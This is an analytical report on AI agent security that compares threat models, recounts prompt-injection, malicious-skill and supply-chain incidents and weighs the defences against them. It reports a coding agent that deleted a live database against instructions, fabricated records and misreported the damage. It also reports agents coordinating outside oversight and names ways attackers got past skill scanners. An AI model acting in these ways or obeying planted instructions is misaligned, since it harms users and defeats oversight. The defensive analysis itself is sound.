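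Better training makes it harder for an attacker to find the rare email that hijacks the agent, but it doesn't limit the damage once they find it. A limit in the harness, such as a list of approved recipients, holds no matter how many versions of the instruction the attacker tests.

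## What threat models have been proposed, and do they fit the attacks?

A list of approved recipients would protect the bookkeeper's invoices but not the passwords saved on her laptop. To choose between defences, she or the company that built her agent needs a threat model, which is a description of who may attack, what they want, how they can get in and what abilities to assume they have.

Threat models for agents are organised in different ways. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten kinds of risk. It was written for OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks dangers in software. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) follows a single attack through seven stages. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) starts from what needs protecting, while Hayum and colleagues, writing for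 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), start from how the owner has set up the agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) covers what can go wrong when agents interact.

| Model | Attacker | Goal | Way in | Assumed powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's ten risks | Outsiders, or the agent itself | Different for each risk | Text, tools, add-ons, memory, other agents | Different for each risk |
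| Promptware kill chain | Anyone who can place text, images or sound where a model will process them | Theft, fraud, spying, running code | The model's input | No access to the victim's computer at the start |
| Three pillars | Outsiders, the user's own agent, or builders of malicious agents | Corrupt the agent, misuse what the user entrusted to it, or harm others | Tools, components, other agents | Up to building agents designed to attack |
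| CNAS's ten factors | Outsiders or insiders who can influence what the agent reads | Whatever the agent's access makes possible | Any input channel | Can hijack the agent |
| Threats among agents | Several cooperating agents, or one compromised agent | Secret coordination, manipulation, spread | Messages and shared storage | Each agent can look harmless on its own |

### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP released its list on 9 December 2025, after consulting hundreds of experts. The announcement names an example for six of the ten risks.

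| Risk | What goes wrong | OWASP's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent does harm with a legitimate tool | Amazon Q |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent act beyond its role | None |
| 4. Supply-chain vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads | GitHub's MCP server |
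| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a command that gives an attacker control | AutoGPT |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information in memory distorts later decisions | Google's Gemini |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | An attacker fakes or intercepts messages | None |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None |
| 9. Exploitation of human trust | A persuasive agent gets a person to approve something harmful | None |
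| 10. Rogue agents | An agent conceals its actions or pursues goals nobody gave it | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these "are not theoretical risks", but their examples only partly support this. EchoLeak was a demonstration, and the prompt planted in Amazon Q never ran. The Replit incident did real damage but involved no attacker. A coding assistant deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing, then invented thousands of records and falsely reported that the deletion was irreversible.

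The supply-chain example fits its category poorly. Researchers showed that someone could hide instructions in a public GitHub message, which an agent would read through GitHub's genuine server, but nobody had poisoned that server. The postmark-mcp package, which had secretly copied users' emails three months earlier, would have been a better example.

OWASP had stronger evidence by June 2026. Its new report on agents cites flaws, suppliers' warnings or breaches for nearly every category, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten risks and finds that coding agents account for most of the new attack data. The workflow program n8n had published 57 security advisories, the most of any project in the survey, followed by Claude Code with 22. These are counts of disclosed flaws,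 so a project that looks hard for its own flaws will publish more of them.

### The promptware kill chain

OWASP's list separates risks that a single attack can combine. Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has become a way of delivering malware, which they call promptware, and that defenders should try to interrupt it at every stage. They describe seven:

1. Initial access: the attacker gets instructions into the model's input, through a web page, email, image or sound recording.
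2. Privilege escalation: the attacker persuades the model to do something it would normally refuse, for example by giving it a role to play. A request that looks routine may not need this stage.
3. Reconnaissance: the planted prompt makes the model check which files, tools and accounts it can reach. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know in advance what sort of agent will read the prompt.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive beyond one session. They may sit in a document until the agent next retrieves it, or the agent may save them in its memory and load them every time.
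5. Command and control: the saved instructions tell the agent to keep fetching new orders from the internet. In a 2024 demonstration, ChatGPT repeatedly checked a GitHub page for commands.
6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other agents, people or systems. Morris II, an experimental worm from March 2024, made email assistants copy the malicious text into the messages they sent.
7. Actions on objective: the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as stealing data, paying out money or running code.

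Attackers can skip or merge stages, although command and control requires persistence.

Brodt and colleagues applied the model to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 involved four or more stages, compared with 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. No case involved more than five stages. Only one included reconnaissance, and two included command and control through prompts.

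These figures are a better guide to what researchers have shown is possible than to what criminals do. Most of the cases are demonstrations, and the analysis doesn't separate them from real attacks. Its first case of financial loss is from November 2024, when someone got Freysa, an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet, to send them $47,000. Freysa was a public game in which players paid to try to do this.

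The rise in cases also depends on where researchers were looking. Eight of the 21 recent cases date from August 2025. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) reports that one project documented more than two dozen new vulnerabilities in coding assistants that month.

### Three abilities that are dangerous together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) proposes a much shorter model for data theft. Its "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication.

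The rule works because this kind of theft requires untrusted content to carry the attacker's order to the agent, private data to steal, and external communication to send that data to the attacker. If an agent reads strangers' emails and private files but cannot send anything, an attacker may still get it to give its owner a false answer, but can't get the files. External communication includes more than email; EchoLeak, for example, sent the text out in an image's web address.

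Willison lists 17 products and services in which such exploits had appeared since April 2023. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But a user who connects one company's email tool to another's file tool can recreate the dangerous combination, and neither company can fix it. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which turns the warning into a design rule, an agent may have two of the three abilities without human approval, but a person must be involved if it has all three.

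The rule does not cover sabotage. The prompt in Amazon Q told the agent to wipe the user's computer, which requires neither access to private data nor a way to send it out. The rule also assumes that the agent's tools are trustworthy, but the postmark-mcp server was not.

### Harm from the agent itself, and from groups of agents

Nichols and colleagues give more attention to dishonest agents. Their report came out of a workshop organised by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, with the research institute RAND and Palo Alto Networks. It has three "pillars":

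- Protect the agent from outsiders, and recover it if they compromise it. Proposals include a list of every component in an agent, so that its owner can trace a faulty one.
- Protect the data, credentials and goals that the user has entrusted to the agent from the agent itself. The user cannot simply deny it access, because it needs that access to work, but can monitor and restrict it from the inside.
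- Protect everyone else from agents that someone has built to attack.

To illustrate the second pillar, they imagine an agent that helps a user choose health insurance. If the agent overlooks something important, it does the job badly but still pursues the user's goal. If someone has set it up to favour one policy, that compromises the user's goal, even if the user would have chosen that policy anyway.

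Schroeder de Witt focuses on threats that an inspector could miss by examining one agent at a time. Agents might hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text, divide an attack into steps that each seem harmless, or pass on malicious instructions. Hayum and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put a jailbreak, text that overrides a model's safety training, into the memory of one agent in a network of a million. After 27 to 31 rounds of one-to-one conversations, the jailbreak had spread to every agent.

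If each affected agent can pass the text to one partner per round, the number affected can at most double each round. Starting from one agent, reaching a million takes at least 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The spread in the experiment was not far from this limit. Real agents differ more from one another and don't meet at random, which should slow the spread, as Hayum and colleagues acknowledge.

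Their example of a cascading failure is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped to wipe nearly $1 trillion from the US stock market in 15 minutes. AI agents could react to one another just as quickly, with wider powers and less predictable behaviour. Agents also have little way to judge whom they are dealing with. Google's Agent2Agent protocol protects the messages between two agents, but doesn't show either of them which model the other runs or who built it.

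### One agent, two models

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent can read and send email, open and change client files, and visit web pages. It keeps a notes file between jobs and never asks for approval. One attacker sends the supplier's email with its hidden request for invoices. Another publishes a PDF skill with a script that copies her saved passwords to an outside server.

In the kill chain, the email attack begins when the agent opens the message. Forwarding invoices is normal work for this agent, so the attacker may not need to overcome any refusal. The hidden text could also contain instructions to list the agent's client folders, write a note that every invoice needs a copy to an outside address, and check a web page each morning for further orders. Finally, it could have the agent add the same text to its replies, where other companies' agents would read it. If the bookkeeper discovers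 the first theft and deletes the email, the attack can continue from the notes file, which she would know to check if she had worked through the stages.

The kill chain would not help her with the skill, because the model never processes the script and so the theft isn't promptware. If the skill's author had written the same instructions as prose in SKILL.md, it would count. One of the 36 cases is a skill file that made Anthropic's Claude Cowork send out a user's files. ClawHavoc, the campaign that filled ClawHub with fake prerequisites, was promptware when an agent ran the harmful command, but ordinary malware when a person did.

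The ten factors from Hayum and colleagues describe the agent's set-up, so they apply to both attacks:

| Factor | The bookkeeper's agent | Would a stricter set-up stop the email attack? | Would it stop the script? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of input channels | Anyone can email it | Partly | No |
| Memory and file storage | Keeps notes between jobs | No, but the order would not last | No |
| Permitted actions and access | Can email anyone | Yes, with approved recipients only | Only if the limits also apply to scripts |
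| Sandboxing | Runs with all her permissions | Partly, with fewer files in reach | Yes, if the passwords are outside the sandbox |
| Monitoring | Nobody reviews its reasoning | Possibly | No |
| Control of the agent's plan | Can change its plan after reading an email | Usually | No |
| Control of data flows | Can attach any file to any email | Yes | No |
| Reversibility | Sends email at once | Yes, if it only wrote drafts | No |
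| Logging | Saves each session | No, but she could trace the theft | No |
| Human checkpoints | Never asks for approval | Yes, if she checks the recipient | Only if she checks the code |

Nearly all of Hayum and colleagues' ten factors help against the email, but only sandboxing reliably helps against the script. They mention skills as one source of an agent's input. But none of the factors covers who wrote an installed add-on or whether anyone has checked it, even though they published the list five weeks after Koi exposed ClawHavoc. They don't rank the factors, because the right set-up depends on the job.

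Sandboxes and approval lists can have flaws. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the code editor Cursor that let an attacker tamper with the agent's environment so that approved commands ran harmful code. The approval list made the attack easier because Cursor ran those commands without asking the user. In OpenAI's Codex, the agent's output could change the boundary of its sandbox.

### Which predictions came true?

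Criminals have used some of the predicted methods repeatedly, while others have appeared only in experiments.

| Predicted threat | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Main cases |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned add-ons, tools and packages | Many confirmed attacks | ClawHavoc, postmark-mcp, LiteLLM, the Paperclip copies |
| Abuse of stolen credentials | Confirmed | Thefts through Trivy and LiteLLM |
| Misuse of an agent's tools | Confirmed | Nx malware that told victims' agents to find secrets |
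| Attacks on others with the help of AI | Confirmed | GTG-1002 |
| Exploitation of trust in an agent's advice | Confirmed, but the harm is unclear | money-radar |
| Hijacking by planted text | One probable case | Cline |
| Unauthorised coordination among agents | Confirmed once, without a malicious person | Hugging Face |
| Poisoned long-term memory | Demonstrations | ChatGPT, the coding tool Windsurf |
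| Remote control through prompts | Demonstrations, and one similar real case | ChatGPT, money-radar |
| Text that spreads between agents | Demonstrations | Morris II |
| Cascading failure among agents | No confirmed case | None |

The models were right about supply chains and about coding agents, which make up a third of the recent cases in the kill chain study. The insurance example also proved accurate. Eleven months after Nichols and colleagues published it, the money-radar skill was steering users towards financial products that paid its author commission. The skill's remotely updated list also came close to command and control, although it listed products rather than new orders.

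The third pillar, malicious agents, also has some support. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes a breach of Mexican government agencies in which AI was the attackers' tool, as it was with GTG-1002. The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance and exploit development, and they exposed roughly 150 GB of data, including sensitive tax information.

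The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. Nobody had built OpenAI's agents to attack that company or hijacked them with a prompt. The breach fits best under OWASP's tenth risk, rogue agents, if that category includes agents that go wrong by themselves. OWASP's Replit example implies that it does, but Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* defines rogue agents as "compromised or malicious". Schroeder de Witt had anticipated the method more closely. His paper's illustration is of two agents that secretly coordinate through a shared message board while an overseer watches. OpenAI's agents also coordinated through a shared board, though they didn't need secret codes.

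The threat models included too little about ordinary crime. ClawHavoc relied on familiar malware and fake instructions, the LiteLLM attack on stolen publishing credentials, and letssendit on an old kind of investment fraud. OWASP's ninth risk covers people who trust an agent too much, but many of ClawHavoc's victims may instead have trusted a stranger's documentation.

This gap is partly deliberate. Nichols and colleagues say they focus on novel threats, and Brodt and colleagues exclude traditional software exploits from promptware. Both choices are reasonable for research, since other specialists already study the older threats. But a builder who used either model as a complete checklist would miss much of what criminals have done. Hayum and colleagues warn against this, noting that agent-specific risks add to existing ones.

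### Could defenders have known where to spend?

Builders had several warnings about malicious add-ons. The postmark-mcp theft happened in September 2025, and Anthropic cautioned users about untrusted skills in October. OWASP put supply chains on its list in December, 49 days before the first known malicious skill appeared on ClawHub. Also in December, researchers at Cato demonstrated a skill that installed ransomware. A marketplace operator could therefore have known that it needed a way to vet publishers and quickly remove malicious skills.

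The warnings included no estimate of how soon the attacks would come or how large they would be. The announcement listed supply chains as one of ten risks and gave no probability for any of them. A builder who took all ten equally seriously would also have paid for defences against memory poisoning and faked messages between agents, which no one has yet seen criminals use.

Asking experts to rank the risks might not have helped either. OWASP also publishes a list of the top ten risks for all applications built on language models, not only agents. The August 2026 edition was the first to check a vote among practitioners against records of past incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but that it would have missed the top ten on the number of incidents alone. It stayed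 first because the vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Misinformation got few votes but had many incidents, and rose from ninth to seventh. Supply-chain risk fell from third to fourth, six months after ClawHavoc.

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to companies working hard to stop it, so that fewer successful attacks reach the records. That may be true, but the count would also be low if criminals had found easier methods or if successful injections had gone unnoticed. Khodayari and colleagues found very few planted instructions aimed at theft, which suggests that few criminals were trying, at least on the open web.

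The incident records are also limited as evidence of crime. OWASP started with 7,714 records and could classify 6,639 of them. According to ReversingLabs, the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products, whether or not anyone has exploited them, so a high count may only mean that researchers have put a lot of work into finding flaws.

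Builders can rely less on such forecasts if they choose defences that work against several threats. OWASP advises builders to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to limit what it can do when that happens. A sandbox limits the damage from both a hijacked agent and a malicious script, so a builder doesn't have to predict which will come first. However, Brodt and colleagues rate sandboxing as hard to deploy, though easy to maintain, and say it seriously restricts what users can do.

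## What did platforms and governments do, and did it help?

A week after the first malicious skill appeared, OpenClaw's community announced that it had removed the first wave, and ClawHub began scanning uploads four days later. Removal worked on skills that somebody had reported, but attackers kept getting new ones past the scanners. Sandboxes and other limits on what an agent can do would have contained more of the damage, but OpenClaw and Claude Code leave sandboxing optional because it makes the agents harder to use. Governments have mostly issued advice.

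### Protections at launch and afterwards

| Platform | At launch | Added later | Early confirmed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | No review or scanning | Scanning after publication (February 2026), then before it (June 2026) | January 2026 |
| OpenClaw | Full access for one trusted owner, optional sandbox | Checks on file access and network traffic, optional reviewer for commands | January 2026, through ClawHub |
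| MCP | No standard way to log in | Login rules (March 2025), protection for access tokens (June 2025) | September 2025 |
| Claude Code | Approval for every file write and command | Optional sandbox, then a classifier in place of most prompts | August 2025, through Nx |

In late January, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, described it as a "weekend project" from two months earlier. It had drawn two million visitors in a week, and he wrote on OpenClaw's blog that it had "grown far beyond what I could maintain alone". He called security the top priority and announced a release with 34 security-related changes. Those changes were to OpenClaw's own code, but almost anyone could still publish on ClawHub.

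Steinberger later said OpenClaw is "built for one trusted person per agent". If only the owner can give orders, there is less reason to question each order, and the agent can have all the owner's access. But some owners had left their agents open to strangers. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack methods, records that on 25 January a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet. Skills are a more basic problem for the design, because every installed skill adds instructions from someone other than the owner.

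In February, *Agents of Chaos* described how twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objected that the researchers had disabled the guardrails, allowed broad shell access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as typical of ordinary use. His objection about the guardrails is fair. But according to OpenClaw's documentation, the default is to run commands on the owner's machine without approval.

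### ClawHub's first eleven days

OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that its researchers found their first malicious skill within minutes of looking. Many of the harmful commands were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md, and the researchers saw no sign that anyone was scanning uploads. They tried several times to reach ClawHub's administrators by email and social media before Steinberger replied.

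In their last update, on 3 February Australian time, they complained that most of the skills were still available in ClawHub's public GitHub repository. OpenClaw's community announced the removal at about the same time, but may have been referring to the marketplace itself, where ClawHub had already deleted several of the attackers' accounts. A marketplace that also keeps its files in a second location has to remove malicious skills from both.

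OpenClaw announced its scanning partnership with VirusTotal on 7 February, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. That was eleven days after the first known malicious skill and six days after Koi's disclosure. OpenClaw described the process:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into an archive and computes a fingerprint of it.
2. If VirusTotal already has a verdict for that fingerprint, ClawHub uses it. Otherwise it uploads the archive, and a language model analyses what the skill does.
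3. ClawHub approves a skill with a "benign" verdict, adds a warning to a "suspicious" one but keeps it available, and blocks downloads of a "malicious" one.
4. It scans every active skill again each day.

The first scan ran after publication, so a malicious skill could be online before the scan finished. OpenClaw warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet" and would miss harmful instructions written in ordinary language. The warning was accurate, as attackers came to rely heavily on such instructions. OpenClaw also promised a threat model, a code audit and a formal process for reporting problems, with response deadlines. Such a process would have helped OpenSourceMalware's researchers a week earlier.

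In June, more than four months after the first attack, ClawHub started checking skills before publishing them instead of afterward. IT Brief New Zealand reports that an AI agent now receives the results of three scanners, including NVIDIA's SkillSpector. ClawHub's own system then weighs them together with the publisher's history and gives the final verdict. SkillSpector's findings cannot block a skill by themselves. OpenClaw has since added a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent and completed an outside security audit.

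### MCP added security early, but against a different threat

Houlé points out in *Announcing OAuth 2.1 support in the Grafbase MCP server* that the first MCP specification, in November 2024, had no framework for checking who was connecting to a server or what they were allowed to do. This was a reasonable simplification at the time. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, users downloaded MCP servers and ran them on their own computers, where a login matters less.

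In March 2025 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project added an authorization framework for servers on the internet. It was based on OAuth, the standard that lets people give one service limited access to their account on another. The early version also required each MCP server to run its own login service, which Houlé calls a problem. The June revision let servers rely on a separate login service (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It also required an agent's software to name the server that each access token is for, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for another.

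The June revision came three months before the first known criminal MCP server, postmark-mcp, but could not have stopped it. The victims had installed the server themselves and authorised it to send their email, so the attacker did not need to steal a token. MCP's designers had invested proactively, but OAuth controls who may use a service and cannot show whether a server's developer is honest.

The protocol also leaves much to server developers. Stack Overflow (2026) notes that the specification does not cover how a server proves its identity to the services behind it, such as a mail provider. A careless developer can therefore follow the specification and still handle the user's keys badly.

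### Claude Code began by asking

Claude Code had a stricter default than OpenClaw, asking for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls these settings "purposefully conservative", but acknowledges that a user could not start a large task and walk away. Anthropic did not vet the skills that people ran with Claude Code. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that in January 2026 no agent maker ran an official registry covering all the skills in use, so users depended on community sites.

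Frequent prompts also became less effective over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by setting up a sandbox, which required new configuration for each new capability. They could also start Claude Code with a setting that skipped every permission check, which was much easier but unsafe in most situations.

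Attackers also used the setting that turns off an agent's permission checks. The Nx malware of August 2025 started its victims' agents this way, and Liu, Chen and colleagues found three malicious skills that abused the same setting. One of them, Plan Refine, also routed all requests to Claude through an attacker's server, which exposed every prompt and document the user sent. Permission prompts therefore offer little protection against a program that can restart the agent without them.

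Anthropic has since replaced most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that checks each tool call and tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* lists this mode as the default on four subscription plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

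OpenClaw offers a similar reviewed mode but keeps it optional. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* says the software should protect people "without taking away operator choice". The two products started with opposite defaults and have moved closer together because users of the strict one wanted fewer interruptions and users of the permissive one needed more protection.

### How well did removal and scanning work?

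Registry operators removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported. This shows that operators act on good evidence, but the researchers point out that malicious skills had circulated for three months before they were detected. The skill format had existed for only about that long, so many of the skills must have been online for less time. Removing a listing also doesn't clean computers that are already infected.

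Some malicious skills would have been easy to stop at submission. The largest publisher in that study reused the same text in every skill, and Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that a similarity check could have caught the campaign with very little computing. On ClawHub, by OpenSourceMalware's count, one account, hightower6eu, was responsible for 354 of 386 malicious skills, including 28 copies of the same fake updater. A limit on uploads from new accounts would have slowed this attacker without anyone having to judge whether the skills were malicious. Attackers could respond by opening more accounts and rewording each copy, but that takes more work.

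Recognising malware that scanners have not seen before is harder. *MalSkills* (2026) tested a new detector on 150,108 skills from seven registries and confirmed that 400 of the 620 flagged skills were malicious. Three of the registries, including ClawHub and skills.sh, already had security checks, yet they contained 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills. This shows that the checks missed many malicious skills, but their failure rate is unknown because nobody outside the registries knows how many they stopped. Some of the 262 may also predate the checks.

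Unit 42's study has the same limitation. It found five malicious skills still available on ClawHub but gives no count of those ClawHub had blocked.

Scanning also creates work for honest authors. Steinberger reported that ClawHub's team closed more than 700 moderation issues in one month, and that about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills had been wrongly marked suspicious. Criminals have little reason to appeal, so the figure is a better measure of the burden than of the scanners' accuracy.

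OpenClaw's developers had a similar burden, receiving 1,309 reports about their own program between 10 January and 30 April, or about twelve a day. They published 535 as genuine security advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, they published only 14. The developers were judging criticism of their own work, but the volume alone is a problem for a reactive strategy. OpenClaw grew faster than its team, and builders who wait for reports of trouble need enough people to sort the real ones from the false ones.

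### How AIR's skill passed the scanners

The security firm AIR demonstrated a gap that better scanning of skill files would not close. AIR published a skill called brand-landingpage, which claimed to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch (The Hacker News, 2026).

To make the skill look trustworthy, AIR first submitted it to a GitHub collection that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which are users' public bookmarks. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and it then appeared under the collection's star count. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

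The skill told the agent to follow the documentation at stitch-design.ai instead of including setup instructions itself. The web address looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. At first the link led to the real Stitch documentation. The scanners AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones used by skills.sh, found a clean package with a plausible link and marked it safe.

Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page behind the link to include instructions for agents to download and run a script. AIR's script only sent the user's email address to the company, but a criminal's script could have done anything the agent had permission to do.

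AIR counted about 26,000 agents from the addresses it received. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR was launching its own managed marketplace for skills at the time. There is good evidence for the attack method, since criminals had already kept malware out of the skills themselves and hosted it elsewhere. Three weeks before AIR's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits had also got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. It concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes.

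A check at publication cannot catch AIR's method because the agent's behaviour depends on both the files in the skill and what the linked page contains when the agent reads it. The scanner can inspect the files and, at best, the page as it is that day, but the attacker can change the page later.

Daily scans help only partly. They could catch an attacker who adds harmful text to the skill itself, as in the Paperclip campaign, because the skill's files change. In AIR's test, the files stayed the same. A scanner could revisit every link, but an attacker can change the page between visits or show the scanner a clean version. A marketplace could ban outside links, but this would rule out many legitimate skills that refer to documentation. It could instead require authors to include a fixed copy, but the copy would go out of date.

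OpenClaw's developers had run into the same problem in their network code. Their code initially checked each web address before letting the agent fetch it. But the computer looks up the address once for the check and again for the fetch, and an attacker can change the result in between. OpenClaw therefore began routing traffic through a control point that can apply the rules when a connection is made. The equivalent for AIR's skill would be to control what the agent may download and run, regardless of which page the instructions came from. AIR had aimed its advertisement at non-technical users, who are the least likely to set up such controls.

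### Recognising attacks or limiting agents

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes probabilistic controls, such as classifiers that try to recognise an attack, from deterministic ones, which enforce a fixed limit whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. It advises against relying on detection alone. Each kind has a different cost for users:

| Defence | What it depends on | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
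| Scanning skills | Recognising a malicious package | Honest skills receive warnings |
| Classifier for tool calls | Recognising a dangerous action | Some legitimate actions fail |
| Approval prompts | A person noticing the danger | Interruptions and fatigue |
| Sandbox | A secure boundary in the right place | Setup for each new capability |
| Approved websites or recipients | A complete and current list | Work stops when a job needs a new one |
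| No access to the user's accounts | Keeping credentials out of reach | The agent cannot do jobs that need a login |

Some developers stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not already publicly indexed. This narrow limit blocks attacks that hide stolen data in a made-up address, as EchoLeak did, without affecting most ordinary browsing.

CaMeL, a stricter design that the Forum describes, turns the user's request into a short program. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. For the bookkeeper, the program would fetch the supplier's email, fill in the form and reply to the sender. The hidden line asking for last month's invoices would arrive as data, and no step in the program sends invoices. The supplier could still put false information in the form. The design relies on the bookkeeper's request to determine the steps in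 advance, so it would be awkward for a request like "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the agent has to read the mail to find out what to do.

Deterministic controls do not stop every attack either. A sandbox that excludes passwords and wallets would contain ClawHavoc's malware if the agent ran the command, but not if the user pasted it into an ordinary command window. A list of approved recipients in the agent's harness would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the server added the extra recipient after the harness approved the message. Detecting the attack required someone to inspect the server or notice that it was sending out copies of messages.

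Limits can also have gaps. OpenClaw's developers say their file-access library is "not a sandbox", because an add-on with permission to run shell commands can bypass it. Some programs can also bypass OpenClaw's network control. The developers had to improve the approval list because an attacker could hide a forbidden command inside a permitted one. OpenClaw now checks for such nested commands, so even a fixed list depends partly on recognising what a command will do.

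Tighter security took useful features away from some OpenClaw users. Steinberger wrote that the team had tightened permissions even though this caused faults in single-computer setups that had worked well. Most of the changes guarded against threats that arise when several people share an agent, which most users never do. The team made them anyway because companies had begun to run OpenClaw in production.

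OpenClaw's developers also say that approval prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, and that users turn them off within minutes. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts people click through can create an illusion of oversight. A weaker default that people leave on may therefore protect them better than a strict one they disable, which is the best argument for Anthropic's classifier. But the classifier can fail to recognise danger, so it works best inside a sandbox that limits the damage.

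### What governments have asked for

The US government began asking about agent security shortly before the attacks on ClawHub. On 8 January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The first known malicious skill appeared on ClawHub 19 days later. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* invited companies, academics and security specialists to explain how to develop and deploy agents securely. By the 9 March deadline, ClawHavoc was over and ClawHub had been scanning skills for a month.

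NIST followed the request with an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, community-developed open protocols, and research into agent security and identity. NIST also planned listening sessions on barriers to adoption and invited comments on an identity concept paper until 2 April. An identity standard could help a company tell which agent is acting and for whom, which MCP's login rules only partly cover.

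None of this requires a builder to do anything. But Pillsbury, a law firm, expects that the resulting standards may later influence government purchasing and the supervision of regulated firms. A company selling agents to a government department might then have to meet an otherwise voluntary standard.

On 30 April the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It uses the example of a hijacked purchasing agent to warn against giving an agent broad access. The guidance is voluntary and came three months after the attacks on ClawHub. It is aimed mainly at organisations that adopt agents. These organisations can limit an agent's access but cannot control what a public marketplace accepts.

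The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is a binding law that can apply to agent software. It covers software sold in the EU, with lighter duties for some non-profit bodies that maintain open-source projects. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the Act's requirements to build products securely take effect in December 2027.

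The reporting duty suits flaws in an agent program better than malicious skills, which come from strangers and may not exploit any flaw. The duty begins only once someone has exploited a flaw, so it can speed up the response to an attack but does not require the builder to spend anything beforehand.

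## When is it rational to wait for attacks before spending?

Putting off security spending until attacks appear can be the cheaper choice for a builder when an attack may never come, the first losses are bearable and the builder can respond quickly. Economists and computer scientists have worked out these conditions, mostly for ordinary companies and often before AI agents existed. Agent platforms meet some of the conditions much better than others.

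### What it is worth to wait and see

Suppose the operator of a new marketplace is considering a defence that costs $10,000. There is a 30% chance that criminals will attack the marketplace. If they do, they will cause a loss of $20,000 in each of two periods unless the defence is in place. By the end of the first period, the operator will know whether the marketplace is under attack and will still have time to add the defence before the second.

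| Strategy | Cost if no attack comes (70%) | Cost if attacks come (30%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never invest | 0 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 12 |
| Wait and see | 0 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 9 |

A defence can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and still be worth postponing. If the operator had to choose between now and never, the defence would be worth buying, because it costs 10 and never defending costs 12 on average. But waiting costs less than either. Compared with investing now, waiting avoids buying an unnecessary defence 70% of the time, which saves 7 on average. It also lets the first attack succeed 30% of the time, which costs an extra 6 on average. The option to wait is therefore worth 1.

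The difference in cost between the two options is small, and if the chance of attack were one in three, waiting would cost the same as investing now. The example also assumes that the defence will cost no more later than it does now, and that the operator bears the whole loss from an attack.

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn applied this reasoning to cybersecurity in 2003. Economists already used it for other business investments, under the name "real options". *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) retells the original example. A company can pay a non-refundable $1 million to hire security consultants for a year. The consultants will save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and the first month's breaches will show which.

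If the company hires them at once, it saves an average of $120,000 a month for twelve months, or $440,000 after the $1 million fee. If it waits a month, it hires them only when the savings are high. Half the time it then gains $1.2 million (eleven months at $200,000, minus the fee), and half the time it gains nothing. The average gain is $600,000, so the option to wait is worth $160,000.

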